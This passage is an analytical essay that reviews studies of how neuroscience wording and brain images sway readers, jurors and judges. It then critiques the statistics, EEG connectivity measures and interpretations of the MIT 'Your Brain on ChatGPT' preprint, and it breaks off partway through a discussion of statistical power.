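Other researchers then had trouble finding the effect. Gruber and Dickerson (2012) gave people an article with a brain image, an artist's picture of a human head, a still from a film or no picture, and the ratings did not differ. In three experiments with 988 people, Hook and Farah found that brain images did little or nothing to improve readers' judgments of research, compared with bar charts or stock photos. In Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first experiment, the neuroscience sentence added 0.88 points to an explanation's rating, and a brain image below the sentence added only 0.05 more.

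Michael and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to replicate McCabe and Castel's result. They had wanted to build on it but could not reproduce it, so they ran the third experiment ten more times, with the original BBC article and a total of 1,971 people. Participants included high school pupils in New Zealand, university students, members of the public and online workers. Five of the versions included the expert criticism, because the original data had oddly shown a larger effect of the image when the article contained it. In the largest experiment, with 529 students, the difference was 0.04 points on the 4-point scale. Only one of the ten, with 68 participants, had a statistically significant result.

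Pooling these results with the original data gave an effect of 0.07 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. The researchers considered whether people had become more sceptical of neuroscience in general since the original study, but their replications of the wording experiment count against that, because neuroscience wording still persuaded people.

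Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, identified one situation in which a brain image does matter. People who had first rated a version without an image rated the version with one about half a standard deviation higher. The image had no effect when people saw the version with it first. This situation is probably rare outside a laboratory, because news readers rarely see the same article both with and without a picture.

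### The fear of brain images as a case of overreading

In a short 2013 article, *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Martha Farah and Cayce Hook pointed out that scholars had been calling brain images "seductive" since the 1990s. Most of the evidence those scholars cited came from two papers, Weisberg and Keil's 2008 study, in which participants saw no images, and McCabe and Castel's.

Farah and Hook also objected that McCabe and Castel's brain image gave readers more relevant information than the bar graph it was compared with. The graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe during television and arithmetic, while the image showed the location and shape of that activity. The article's argument rested on the similarity of activity in the two tasks, so the image supported it slightly better. Readers who found the article with the brain image more convincing may have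 been responding to that information.

Farah and Hook suggested that the idea survived partly because it suited psychologists who felt that brain imaging was taking their funding. It was also so plausible that people did not examine it closely, and journals may have been less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, had already described another kind of seductive allure, "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew".

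Michael and colleagues collected examples of scholars who claimed more than the data supported. An article in an education journal, while warning against being too easily impressed by neuroscience, stated that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe a claim, although McCabe and Castel had tested neither group. As with the MIT preprint, the overreading was a conclusion about people the study did not include.

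Farah and Hook's criticism applies to images, and their article does not show that neuroscience has no persuasive power. Hook told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that neuroscience may well persuade people, but that this effect need not come from the images.

### Pooling sixty experiments

Bennett and McLaughlin combined this research in a 2023 meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations, all from people without a degree in a relevant field. Väth and colleagues treat it as confirming that the effect exists. The average standardised effect was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of people who saw the neuroscience gave a higher rating than the average person who did not, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect.

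The effect varied widely around the average of 0.25. Bennett and McLaughlin calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72, so in some settings neuroscience might even make a claim less persuasive. Removing eight outlying experiments lowered the average to 0.20 and narrowed this range to between 0.00 and 0.40. They also found signs that small studies without an effect had gone unpublished, and only one of the four unpublished studies they located had found a significant effect. The true average may therefore be somewhat lower.

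Text had a stronger effect than images, consistent with the separate experiments. The average effect was 0.28 in experiments where each person saw material both with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 where each person saw only one kind. This fits Schweitzer's finding about presentation order.

Neuroscience content raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or the reader's own sense of understanding by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, and agreement with the text's conclusion by 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of people who saw the neuroscience content would score above the comparison group's average on those ratings, and about 54 percent would on agreement. Bennett and McLaughlin made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs more caution than the overall average.

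The figure for agreement should also be read with caution because 11 of the 18 experiments in that group tested an image with the same BBC article about lie detection. These were the ten experiments by Michael and colleagues and the one they were repeating. The low figure is therefore better evidence about adding a picture to an article that already discusses the brain than about adding neuroscience to an article that does not. But the effects in the other seven experiments were also small, from −0.08 to 0.12.

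In a 2014 experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, participants read a mock news article about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience greatly increased how well people thought they understood the research, by 0.94 standard deviations, but it did not make the article more convincing to them or help them spot a flaw in the study.

The meta-analysis found that expertise in the relevant field predicted who responds to neuroscience, while age, general education and performance on reasoning tests did not reliably do so. The effect of neuroscience did not clearly weaken over the 15 years of research.

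### Jurors and judges

The experiments described so far measured opinions, but researchers who study courts have measured decisions, usually by asking people to read a criminal case and act as jurors. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviewed the experiments in which a defendant's lawyers used evidence about the brain.

Brain evidence sometimes helped the defendant, depending on what jurors had to decide. In all three studies of the death penalty, it reduced death sentences for at least some defendants. Greene and Cahill (2012) gave 208 mock jurors a case in which a man with psychosis had murdered his cellmate. When an expert had said the man was likely to be dangerous in future, jurors were 12 times less likely to choose death if the defence also presented test results suggesting damage to the front of his brain. The test results made no difference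 for a man with a low risk of violence. In two other studies, with 394 and 1,170 people, brain evidence also led more mock jurors to find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity.

Neuroscience evidence mostly did not change ordinary verdicts or prison terms. Schweitzer, Saks and others ran four experiments in 2011 with a total of 1,374 people. A neuroscientist's testimony alone did not change verdicts or sentences. Testimony combined with brain images reduced guilty verdicts by 12 percent compared with a case in which only the lawyer mentioned a neurological defect. But in every experiment in the review that compared testimony plus images with the same testimony alone, including these, the images did not reliably add to the effect.

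Brain evidence may be relevant in court, whereas the neuroscience in the experiments on explanations was irrelevant by design. A lenient decision in such a case therefore does not show that brain evidence has clouded anyone's judgment. Allen and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a man convicted of sexual assault had a large tumour in a part of the brain involved in impulse control, and told others that he had an impulse control disorder. The first group recommended shorter sentences, and many people would consider a tumour a good reason for that.

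Brain evidence can also hurt a defendant. Someone whose violence has a physical cause may seem less to blame, but also more likely to be violent again. In a 2022 experiment, Perricone and colleagues varied the stated purpose of prison. Neuroscientific evidence led people to recommend longer sentences when the purpose was to protect the public or give the defendant time for rehabilitation, and shorter sentences when it was retribution. On average, the evidence had no effect on sentence length. Which way neuroscience sways people may therefore depend on what they already want a decision to achieve.

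Most of this research uses volunteers in place of jurors, but Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) ran an experiment with real US judges. In some versions the defence presented the neuroscientific evidence as a reason for leniency, and in others the prosecution presented it as a reason for severity. Aono and colleagues report that expert testimony about neuroscience reduced the sentences that judges gave. This is the best evidence that such information can influence experienced officials in the kind of decision their job requires. It is one experiment, though, and here too the testimony concerned the defendant being sentenced, so a judge who takes a biological cause into account may be applying the law correctly.

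### From laboratory ratings to AI policy

No published experiment appears to have tested neuroscience framing on a claim about AI, so applying existing results to the debate over AI in schools is an extrapolation. The closest experiments concern other public questions, and their results are mixed. Munro and Munro (2014) found that people rated fMRI evidence as better than cognitive testing for judging whether a politician was fit to stay in office. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (2017) found that neuroscience had only a modest impact on how much free will people attribute to someone with an addiction. Väth and colleagues discuss a study of attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines in which plain wording seems to have worked better than technical language.

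In most of the wording experiments, researchers took an explanation that was complete without neuroscience and added a neuroscience sentence that contributed nothing. Campaigners who cite the MIT preprint use neuroscience differently. They present the brain recordings as evidence for their claim, and the recordings are at least relevant to it, even if they support it weakly. Munro and Munro compared a brain measure with a behavioural measure of the same thing, which is closer to what one would want to know about AI.

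The audience matters as well. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* criticises research on brain images for ignoring older theories of persuasion. Under those theories, the effect of a brain image should depend on whether it is central to the message and whether the audience is motivated to think about it. Participants in the laboratory usually had little reason to care about the topic, and some were paid 20 cents. A legislator with a bill on AI in schools has constituents, allies and opponents to think about, and has often taken a position already.

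Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people rated neuroscientific research more highly when its conclusions agreed with what they already believed. As Weisberg and colleagues note, the experiment had no version without neuroscience, so people might have treated any research they agreed with the same way. Either way, a legislator who already wants to restrict chatbots is likely to be impressed by a brain study that supports the restriction, so citing the study is not evidence that it changed their mind.

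The laboratory research supports a few modest expectations about legislators. Most of them have no training in neuroscience, and nothing else reliably protected people in the experiments, so there is no reason to think that general education or intelligence makes legislators immune to the appeal of neuroscience wording. They may find a short briefing that mentions the brain more satisfying than an equally good one that does not, and may overestimate how well they understand the subject. It seems plausible that they would then ask fewer questions about it, but these experiments did not test that.

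These experiments also can't predict how anyone will vote. Participants usually read a text once and rated it within minutes, without hearing an opposing argument. Legislators hear from opponents and can ask their staff to check a study. In a 2011 mock trial by McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, written fMRI evidence that a defendant was lying increased guilty verdicts, but it had less influence when someone questioned its validity. But a legislator may also see the same claim about chatbots and the brain dozens of times in a few months, and may then hear it from parents. An experiment with a single reading could underestimate the effect of that repetition.

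Researchers could run a more direct test fairly cheaply by giving each legislative staff member one of three short briefings on AI in schools. The first would report weaker brain connectivity among chatbot users, the second lower scores on a test taken without the chatbot, and the third both. The staff would then say which rule they would recommend and how confident they were. Comparing brain recordings with test scores is more important than comparing either with no evidence, because supporters of a bill will nearly always have some study to cite.

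## The MIT study of brain activity during essay writing with ChatGPT

The MIT preprint compared people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Kosmyna and colleagues wanted to know whether the essays and the writers' brain activity differed, what people remembered afterwards, and whether they felt the essay was their own. The paper has 206 pages and 92 figures, and most people who discuss it have probably read only the abstract. In several places, the abstract makes stronger claims than the tables at the back support. The MIT Media Lab's web page on the study lists no journal version.

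### Three essays and an optional fourth

The team recruited 60 adults and reports on 54 who came to at least three sessions. Most were students, and the average age was 22.9. The reported standard deviation of 1.69 years is too small for a group of 54 that included a 39-year-old, so the reported age range of 18 to 39 may be the range the team was willing to accept. The team randomly assigned participants to three groups of 18, balanced for age and gender.

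Each session took about an hour. An experimenter fitted a headset with 32 electrodes, and the participant spent six minutes on a calibration test that included mental arithmetic and sitting still. Participants then chose one of three essay questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support or whether having too many choices is a problem. They had 20 minutes to write, and the experimenter told them when 10, 5 and 2 minutes remained.

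The ChatGPT group used an account that the team supplied. The search group could visit any website but no chatbot, and their searches included "-ai" to keep out AI-written answers. The third group had only a text editor. Right after the writing, an experimenter asked everyone whether they could quote a sentence from the essay without looking, how much of it was theirs and whether they were satisfied with it. Everyone did this three times, with different essay questions, during a four-month study.

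Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, and the team switched their conditions without telling them beforehand. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and nine who had written unaided now used ChatGPT. Each chose one of the three topics they had already written about. Nobody from the search group took part.

The rules encouraged participants to use ChatGPT hurriedly. Their most common request was to write the essay, and the team reports that most people in both tool groups focused on reusing the tool's output because time was short. But one participant said that ChatGPT had only checked grammar and that "everything else came from the brain", and three others used it just for translation. In the report that Scientific American reprinted, the education researcher Guido Makransky called the paper interesting but added that students "would and should interact with AI in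 a different way" in the real world.

### Memory, ownership and essay quality

Several of the study's findings do not depend on the EEG. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from an essay they had finished minutes earlier, compared with two people in each of the other groups. None of the ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly. The table shows how many people, out of 18, quoted correctly and how many said the essay was fully theirs.

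| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quote, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Correct quote, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Correct quote, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The first-session gap in quoting is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It also makes sense, because it is hard to quote a sentence one pasted rather than composed. The gap mostly closed once people knew the question was coming. In session 3, six ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, against two in each of the other groups. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large between two groups of 18 would still appear about 23 percent of the time.

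Kosmyna and colleagues describe this as an impairment that persisted in a weaker form. Alternatively, ChatGPT users may not have tried to remember their wording in session 1, but did try later, when they had a reason to. Either way, the finding is about how well people remember the wording of their own essays. The study did not test whether people knew more about a subject, or wrote better, after three sessions than before.

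Answers about ownership were more mixed than the abstract suggests. In session 1, more ChatGPT users than search users called the essay fully theirs, but three ChatGPT users said that none of it was, which nobody in the other groups said. By session 3, the ChatGPT group clearly claimed less ownership than the others. This is hard to interpret, because someone who says that a partly pasted essay is only partly theirs is probably just being accurate. The team also writes in its conclusion that the no-tool group reported higher satisfaction, but in the session 1 interviews 15 of the 18 people in that group were satisfied, compared with 17 ChatGPT users and all 18 search users.

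Two English teachers marked the essays from 0 to 5 on measures such as vocabulary, organisation, content and uniqueness. They did not know that the writers had been split into groups. They described some essays as close to perfect in language and structure but "soulless", and gave these lower marks for content and uniqueness and higher marks for language, structure and accuracy. The team also built an automatic marker from an AI model, which tended to give every essay about a 4.

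According to the abstract, the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". The marks do not support the claim about scoring. On the question about too many choices, both the teachers and the automatic marker rated the content of unaided essays low and that of ChatGPT essays high. On the question about a perfect society, the teachers gave ChatGPT essays high marks for structure and unaided essays marks near or below average. On the philanthropy question, though, the automatic marker gave the unaided essays higher marks for structure. The team discusses the marks topic by topic, and the text gives neither an average for each group nor a test of whether the averages differ.

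The evidence that ChatGPT made essays more alike is better. Essays from the ChatGPT group resembled each other more than essays from the no-tool group did, and the no-tool group used about 60 percent fewer names, places and dates. The teachers independently noticed recurring phrasing. But the team goes too far in concluding that the teachers detected the AI-written essays, because it reports elsewhere that they could not say exactly which essays were written with AI.

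### How the team measured connectivity

The EEG results all come from a directed measure of connectivity called the dynamic direct transfer function (dDTF). For two electrodes, A and B, the team fitted a model that predicts each signal from the last few values of both, usually the last five, which cover 10 milliseconds. If A's recent values improve the prediction of B, then A counts as influencing B. B's influence on A is measured separately and can be larger or smaller.

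The team then calculated the size of this influence in each frequency band, and multiplied it by a second quantity that expresses how closely the two signals vary together:

$$\mathrm{dDTF}_{ij}(f) = \mathrm{DTF}_{ij}(f)\cdot\gamma_{ij}^2(f)$$

Here $\mathrm{DTF}_{ij}(f)$ is the share of the signal at one electrode, at frequency $f$, that the model attributes to the other electrode, and $\gamma_{ij}^2(f)$ is the second quantity. A high value means that one signal is a good predictor of the other's later values. "Influence" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

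The second quantity is supposed to be partial coherence, which discounts any relation that runs through a third electrode. That is why the measure has "direct" in its name. But the formula that Kosmyna and colleagues print is the square of ordinary coherence, which does not discount these relations. This may just be loose notation, but if they followed the printed formula in their calculation, some connections they treat as direct could be indirect.

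The study's results for "low delta", the slowest brain waves it measured, show some of the largest differences between groups but are the least reliable. The team analysed the recordings in one-second windows, and each low-delta wave takes between 1.2 and 5 seconds, so no window contains a whole one.

### What 79 against 42 counts

The 32 electrodes give 1,024 combinations of a sending and a receiving electrode. The team tested each combination for a difference between two groups and kept those where the difference was significant. Whether the tests were strict enough, given how many there were, is a separate issue. In the alpha band, the team reports 79 significant connections for the no-tool group and 42 for the ChatGPT group. In the theta band, it reports 65 and 29.

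The appendix makes clear that these numbers count the pairs of electrodes at which one group had a reliably higher value than the other. In alpha, the no-tool group was higher at 79 pairs, the ChatGPT group was higher at 42, and there was no reliable difference at the other 903. The main text presents the counts as the connections that each group had, so a reader could easily conclude that the brains of ChatGPT users were about half as connected. The table gives the counts for all four bands, with the sum of the dDTF values over the pairs that differed.

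| Band | Pairs higher without tools | Pairs higher with ChatGPT | Sum, no tool | Sum, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 78 | 31 | 2.545 | 1.653 |
| Theta | 65 | 29 | 2.055 | 1.656 |
| Alpha | 79 | 42 | 2.730 | 2.222 |
| Beta | 49 | 58 | 2.681 | 2.451 |

In the beta band, which the team associates with concentration and active thinking, the ChatGPT group had the stronger connection at more pairs than the no-tool group did. According to the main text, no beta or theta connection was stronger in the ChatGPT group than in the no-tool group, but the appendix lists 58 such beta connections and 29 such theta connections.

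The 79 pairs are not separate findings. All ten of the strongest alpha differences end at one of three electrodes, and five of them end at the same one, near the right temple. Eight of the ten strongest delta differences end at a single electrode on the left of the forehead. If something changed the signal at one electrode in one group, many of the measured connections to it could shift together.

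Still, where the two groups differed in the delta, theta and alpha bands, the unaided writers usually had higher values. This is the study's main EEG finding, and it is a weaker claim than "half as many connections".

### Did connectivity fall as the tools did more?

In the abstract, Kosmyna and colleagues make a bolder claim, that cognitive activity "scaled down in relation to external tool use", from the group with no tool to the search engine group to the ChatGPT group. If true, this would be rather impressive, because an ordered pattern across three groups is less likely to arise by chance than a difference between two.

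The team did compare the ChatGPT group directly with the search group, and the scale does not appear there. These are the sums over the pairs at which those two groups differed:

| Band | Sum, ChatGPT | Sum, search engine | Pairs higher with ChatGPT | Pairs higher with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.987 | 0.943 | 28 | 19 |
| Theta | 0.920 | 0.826 | 22 | 23 |
| Alpha | 0.891 | 0.901 | 21 | 27 |
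| Beta | 0.540 | 0.434 | 11 | 12 |

The ChatGPT group had higher summed connectivity than the search group in three of the four bands, including theta, where it was 11 percent higher. In alpha, it was about 1 percent lower. If connectivity falls as the tool does more of the work, the search group should have had the higher sum in all four bands.

The ranking seems to come from comparing each tool group with the no-tool group. According to the discussion section, connectivity was 34 to 48 percent lower in the search group and up to 55 percent lower in the ChatGPT group. However, the sums in the appendix suggest the reverse. The ChatGPT group was 19, 19 and 35 percent below the no-tool group in the alpha, theta and delta bands, and the search group was 32, 49 and 55 percent below it.

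These percentages don't show that search engines reduce brain connectivity more than ChatGPT does, because each covers only the pairs at which the two groups being compared differed, and those pairs vary between comparisons. In alpha, the ChatGPT group differed from the no-tool group at 121 pairs and the search group at only 18. These counts are the best support for the team's ranking, because they mean that the search users' recordings looked more like those of the unaided writers. The team also reports the lowest connectivity in the ChatGPT group in every band for happiness, the one essay topic it analysed separately, though it calls that analysis speculative. The data are compatible with the team's ranking, but also with two tool groups that differ from the no-tool group in different ways and hardly differ in overall connectivity strength.

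### What theta and alpha could mean

Kosmyna and colleagues take theta as a sign of working memory and mental effort, so they write that the unaided writers' higher theta connectivity "strongly suggests" a greater cognitive load. They take alpha as a sign of inward attention and the search for ideas, and conclude that the ChatGPT users did less creative searching of their own. Both conclusions are reverse inferences, which infer a mental process from brain activity, and neither band is specific to the processes the researchers assign to it.

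The ChatGPT users had more theta connectivity than the search users. If more theta connectivity means more working memory load, then the ChatGPT users carried a heavier load than people who had to find, read and combine web pages. The team instead interprets the ChatGPT group's higher values in this comparison as a sign of planning and "potentially more efficient cognitive processing", and says that the search users relied more on memory. It therefore treats the same kind of difference as effort when the no-tool group is ahead and as efficiency when the ChatGPT group is ahead.

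The team also interprets slow brain rhythms in two different ways. It reads strong frontal delta connectivity in the no-tool group as a sign of deep engagement. But to explain high values in people who used ChatGPT in the fourth session, it cites earlier research that linked strong frontal delta and theta coherence to poor writing and difficulty with the task. If that research applies, the no-tool group's frontal delta connectivity might mean that they were struggling.

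The differences may also have more mundane explanations. The no-tool group spent its 20 minutes thinking and typing. The ChatGPT group typed requests, waited, read, copied and edited, and the search group scrolled through web pages. These activities involve different eye and hand movements, and the team mentions the planning of typing movements as a possible reason for the no-tool group's higher beta. The team did not divide the task into stages, such as finding ideas and writing them down, so the 20-minute average mixes them. Stanković and colleagues also think the results allow a more conservative interpretation.

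The recordings might still allow two tests of the team's interpretation, neither of which the paper reports. The first would compare people within the ChatGPT group, since some pasted whole passages and others only checked grammar. If lower connectivity reflects letting ChatGPT do the thinking, the people who copied most should have the lowest connectivity. The second would use the two minutes of rest during calibration to check whether the groups already differed before anyone started writing.

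### Efficiency or disengagement

Connectivity also changed from session to session. Among the ChatGPT users, the alpha sum fell from 0.547 in session 1 to 0.285 in session 2 and 0.107 in session 3. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this decline as "a neural efficiency adaptation", in which brain activity becomes less widespread as people gain experience with a task and practice streamlines the work. They suggest the same explanation for the search group, whose connectivity also fell.

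But when the ChatGPT group has lower connectivity than the no-tool group, the team treats this as weaker engagement. The ChatGPT users had practised a different and easier task, so their lower brain activity could mean that they were disengaged or simply that the task required less. A possible defence of the team's reading is that practice can explain a fall over time within one group, but not a difference between two groups that have both written three essays. This doesn't rule out the difference in tasks as the explanation.

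The no-tool group's results do not help the team's case either. The group's connectivity rose steeply from session 1 to session 2. Beta then kept rising, but the alpha sum fell from 0.797 to 0.470, the theta sum from 0.805 to 0.335 and the delta sum from 1.174 to 0.265. The team offers a third explanation for these declines, "diminishing returns of practice or mental fatigue".

Lower connectivity is interpreted in three ways in the paper, depending on who shows it. Any of the three could be right for the people it describes, but choosing between them requires a measure of performance, which the EEG doesn't provide. Efficiency is the better description if connectivity falls and people still do the task as well, even after the tool is taken away, while disengagement is the better one if they do it worse. The brain data in Soltanlou's study of multiplication practice could be interpreted because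 the children also took arithmetic tests. The MIT study has essay marks, but they are mixed and belong to essays that ChatGPT partly wrote, so they don't measure what the writers could do.

### The fourth session

Only the fourth session could provide evidence about lasting effects, because nine people who had used ChatGPT three times then had to write without it. The table compares their EEG with that of unaided writers in the earlier sessions. The numbers are again sums of dDTF values, here over the pairs that differed among the four sessions.

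| Band | No-tool group, session 1 | No-tool group, session 2 | No-tool group, session 3 | Former ChatGPT users writing unaided, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.178 | 1.174 | 0.265 | 0.257 |
| Theta | 0.026 | 0.805 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Alpha | 0.051 | 0.797 | 0.470 | 0.237 |
| Beta | 0.118 | 0.509 | 1.324 | 0.398 |

In every frequency band, the former ChatGPT users' connectivity was above the no-tool group's level in its first session and below its levels in the second and third. The team suggests that ChatGPT had done some of the planning, so these writers' planning networks had not strengthened as they had in people who practised unaided. The team also finds it "encouraging" that the former ChatGPT users still concentrated. Their delta connectivity was about 45 percent above the no-tool group's starting level.

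The last column of this table contains different people from the earlier columns, so the table does not show one group's progress over four sessions, though it looks that way. The study could have compared the nine former ChatGPT users with their own three earlier sessions with ChatGPT, and done the same for the nine who switched the other way. Making such comparisons is the usual reason for having participants switch. The main analysis instead compares each set of nine with nine other people who had used the same tool earlier.

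The results can also be explained without cognitive debt. Suppose that connectivity depends only on how used people are to the situation and how many unaided essays they have already written in it. In session 1, the headset, the countdown and the type of question were all new to the no-tool group. By session 2 the group had written one such essay, and its alpha connectivity was 15 times higher. The former ChatGPT users already knew the room, the clock and even the topic when they arrived at session 4, so their connectivity should be higher than a newcomer's. But this was their first unaided essay, so it should be lower than that of people writing their second or third. This is the observed pattern, and it would be the same if the first three sessions had not affected their ability to write.

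To tell the two explanations apart, the study would have needed a group that wore the headset for three sessions while doing something other than writing essays, then wrote unaided in session 4. If the former ChatGPT users matched this group, they would only have missed some practice. If the users did worse, using ChatGPT would itself have done harm. A group that wrote unaided in all four sessions would have shown how a fourth visit and a repeated topic affect the signal, which is hard to predict because the signal fell so much between sessions 2 and 3. Switching the search group to unaided writing as well would have shown whether any effect was specific to AI.

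Pupils who let a chatbot write the essays that were supposed to teach them to write will presumably write worse than pupils who did the work, and a teacher may well care about that more than about any EEG result. But pupils can make up for missed practice by practising, and they would have missed just as much if they had watched television instead. Missing practice is different from having one's brain weakened by ChatGPT, and the results of the fourth session don't distinguish between the two.

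The nine people who switched to ChatGPT after three unaided essays had higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in any of its three sessions. Their summed theta connectivity was 1.087, compared with 0.394, 0.260 and 0.132 for the ChatGPT group. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest, based on this, that it may be better for students to work unaided first and bring in AI later. I think this is sensible advice, but the comparison is not good evidence for it. The nine were using ChatGPT for the first time in the study, and the team mentions novelty as a possible cause of the higher connectivity. They were also rewriting an essay on a topic they knew, which the ChatGPT group had not done in its three sessions.

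#### Who could quote in session 4

The behavioural results of this session would be more informative than the EEG if it were clear which results came from which group. In one group of nine people, seven could not quote from their new essay and one quoted correctly. In the other group, one could not quote and seven quoted correctly.

The paper contradicts itself about which group struggled to quote their essays in session 4. In the results section, it is the "reassigned" ChatGPT group, who used ChatGPT in that session after writing three essays unaided. In the discussion, it is the people "from original LLM group", who had used ChatGPT in the first three sessions and now wrote without it. If the results section is right, quoting depends on whether someone has just used ChatGPT, and seven of nine former users did fine as soon as they wrote for themselves. If the discussion is right, the former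 users had a memory problem that lasted after they stopped using ChatGPT, as the team argues.

The first version fits somewhat better with session 1, when people writing their first ChatGPT essay could not quote from it either. If the second version is right, these participants were much worse at quoting an essay they wrote entirely themselves than their group had been at quoting its ChatGPT essays in session 3, when 12 of 18 quoted correctly. But the paper's text is inconsistent enough that only the team's records could settle which version is right.

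Another finding from session 4 is easier to interpret. The team asked people whether they recognised the three topics they had written about before. All nine from the original no-tool group recognised all three, but only three of the nine from the original ChatGPT group did. The groups are too small for the exact numbers to carry much weight, but a gap like this would rarely arise by chance, and it suggests that people remembered the essays they wrote with ChatGPT less well. It doesn't show whether their memory in general had got worse.

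### What the authors mean by cognitive debt

Near the end of the paper, Kosmyna and colleagues define the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt" from its title. They mean a condition in which people repeatedly rely on systems such as chatbots instead of making the mental effort that independent thinking requires. They write that the debt "defers mental effort in the short term" but leads to long-term harms such as less critical inquiry, less creativity and more vulnerability to manipulation.

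The definition combines reduced effort, which the study observed, with long-term costs, which it could not observe. It is plausible that people put in less effort while ChatGPT writes for them, and the behaviour in session 1 supports this. The long-term costs are what make it a debt. The study did not measure critical inquiry or vulnerability to manipulation, and its only measure of creativity was the teachers' marks for uniqueness.

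The team's evidence here is mainly about vocabulary. In session 4, the former ChatGPT users kept repeating certain phrases, and the team concludes that they were focusing on a narrower set of ideas. For example, in essays on thinking before speaking, they reused "before speaking", which had been common in the ChatGPT essays. On courage, they used "to show", and on the perfect society they put "perfect" in quotation marks, as the ChatGPT essays had done.

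The quotation marks could well be a habit picked up from ChatGPT. The rest is less convincing because the phrases are close to the essay questions. The assignments asked whether we should always "think before we speak", and whether it is more courageous "to show vulnerability" than "to show strength". The team notes that most participants, regardless of group, used "to show". The team also warns in the paper that the finding is preliminary and needs a larger sample, but the title doesn't reflect this.

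### The authors' case and their caveats

The best argument for the team's interpretation is that the behavioural results match the EEG results. The unaided writers had the highest connectivity in most bands, remembered their essays well and felt the essays were their own. The ChatGPT users had lower connectivity, could not quote their essays and felt less sure the work was theirs. Because theta and alpha rhythms play a part in forming memories, the team infers that the ChatGPT users copied text without processing it deeply, and so did not store it. Poldrack asked for this kind of support from outside the brain. Random assignment also means that the groups should not have differed much to begin with.

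The agreement between connectivity and quoting makes it more likely that the ChatGPT users were doing less of the mental work during the task. But the two measures don't agree in the search group. Search users had about half the theta connectivity of unaided writers at the electrode pairs where the groups differed, yet they quoted their essays practically as well (15 correct against 16 in session 1, and 16 against 16 after that). If low theta connectivity went with poor memory, they should have had trouble too. The paper also doesn't report whether, within a group, the people with lower connectivity were the ones who could not quote. A simpler explanation for all three groups is that people remember sentences they composed or worked through, and ChatGPT users had done less of that.

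The team goes further in its discussion, writing that brain dynamics during writing "not only predicted but also shaped" memory and the sense of authorship. The design could not establish this, because the experiment changed which tool people used, and the tool could have affected the EEG readings and memory separately.

Elsewhere Kosmyna and colleagues are more careful. They fill the EEG sections with "likely", "possibly" and "might", hope that the work will serve as "a preliminary guide", and call for longer studies. They list these limitations:

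- The participants were few and came from a handful of universities close to one another.
- The study used a single chatbot, so the results may not carry over to others.
- The analysis did not separate the stages of writing an essay.
- The EEG analysis covered connectivity and left out the strength of the rhythms themselves, which could have shed light on the question of efficiency.
- Essay writing in an educational setting may not represent other tasks.

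The researchers also do not recommend keeping AI away from students altogether. They suggest that students first make enough effort on their own, and that AI might later take over routine parts of the writing while students still handle the ideas, organisation and revision.

"Your Brain on ChatGPT" does not list among its limitations that session 4 had no comparison group for practice, an omission that matters more for the claim about debt than any limitation it does list. A larger and more varied sample, the remedy it proposes most often, would not fix this. With 5,400 participants in the same design, former ChatGPT users might still fall between newcomers and practised writers, and either cognitive debt or a lack of practice could explain the result.

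## Sample size, statistical testing and later brain studies of AI use

More participants in the MIT study would help show whether the groups' brain signals really differed and by how much, but would not supply the comparison group that session 4 lacked. The EEG results come from groups of 18 people in the first three sessions and groups of nine in session 4.

### Why small studies mislead in both directions

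Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With two groups of nine people and a true difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), a standard test at the 0.05 level detects the difference about 17 percent of the time. Researchers who miss it might report that the tool made no difference. Even if the true difference were a full standard deviation, the test would miss it about half the time.

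| People per group | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 1.0 | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17% | 51% | 1.00 |
| 18 | 31% | 83% | 0.68 |
| 64 | 80% | over 99% | 0.35 |

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With nine people per group, the two averages have to be a full standard deviation apart to pass the test. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction is at least double the true size. According to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*, small studies can detect a true effect only when they happen to overestimate it a lot. Those are also the studies that researchers and journals most like to publish. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric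 neuroimaging* explains, so halving it takes four times as many people.

The MIT team used tests that combine several sessions per person, which can add some power, so the table is only a rough guide to its study. Small samples can still detect large differences. The first-session gap in quoting was so wide that 18 people per group were plenty to detect it, but the EEG differences may be much smaller.

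### The share of significant findings that are true

Low power also makes a significant result less trustworthy. In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues brought this point to many neuroscientists with a short formula:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)\,R}{(1-\beta)\,R + \alpha}$$

- $\mathrm{PPV}$, the positive predictive value, is the share of significant findings that are true.
- $1-\beta$ is the power.
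- $R$ is the odds, before the study, that the effect exists.
- $\alpha$ is the significance threshold, usually 0.05.

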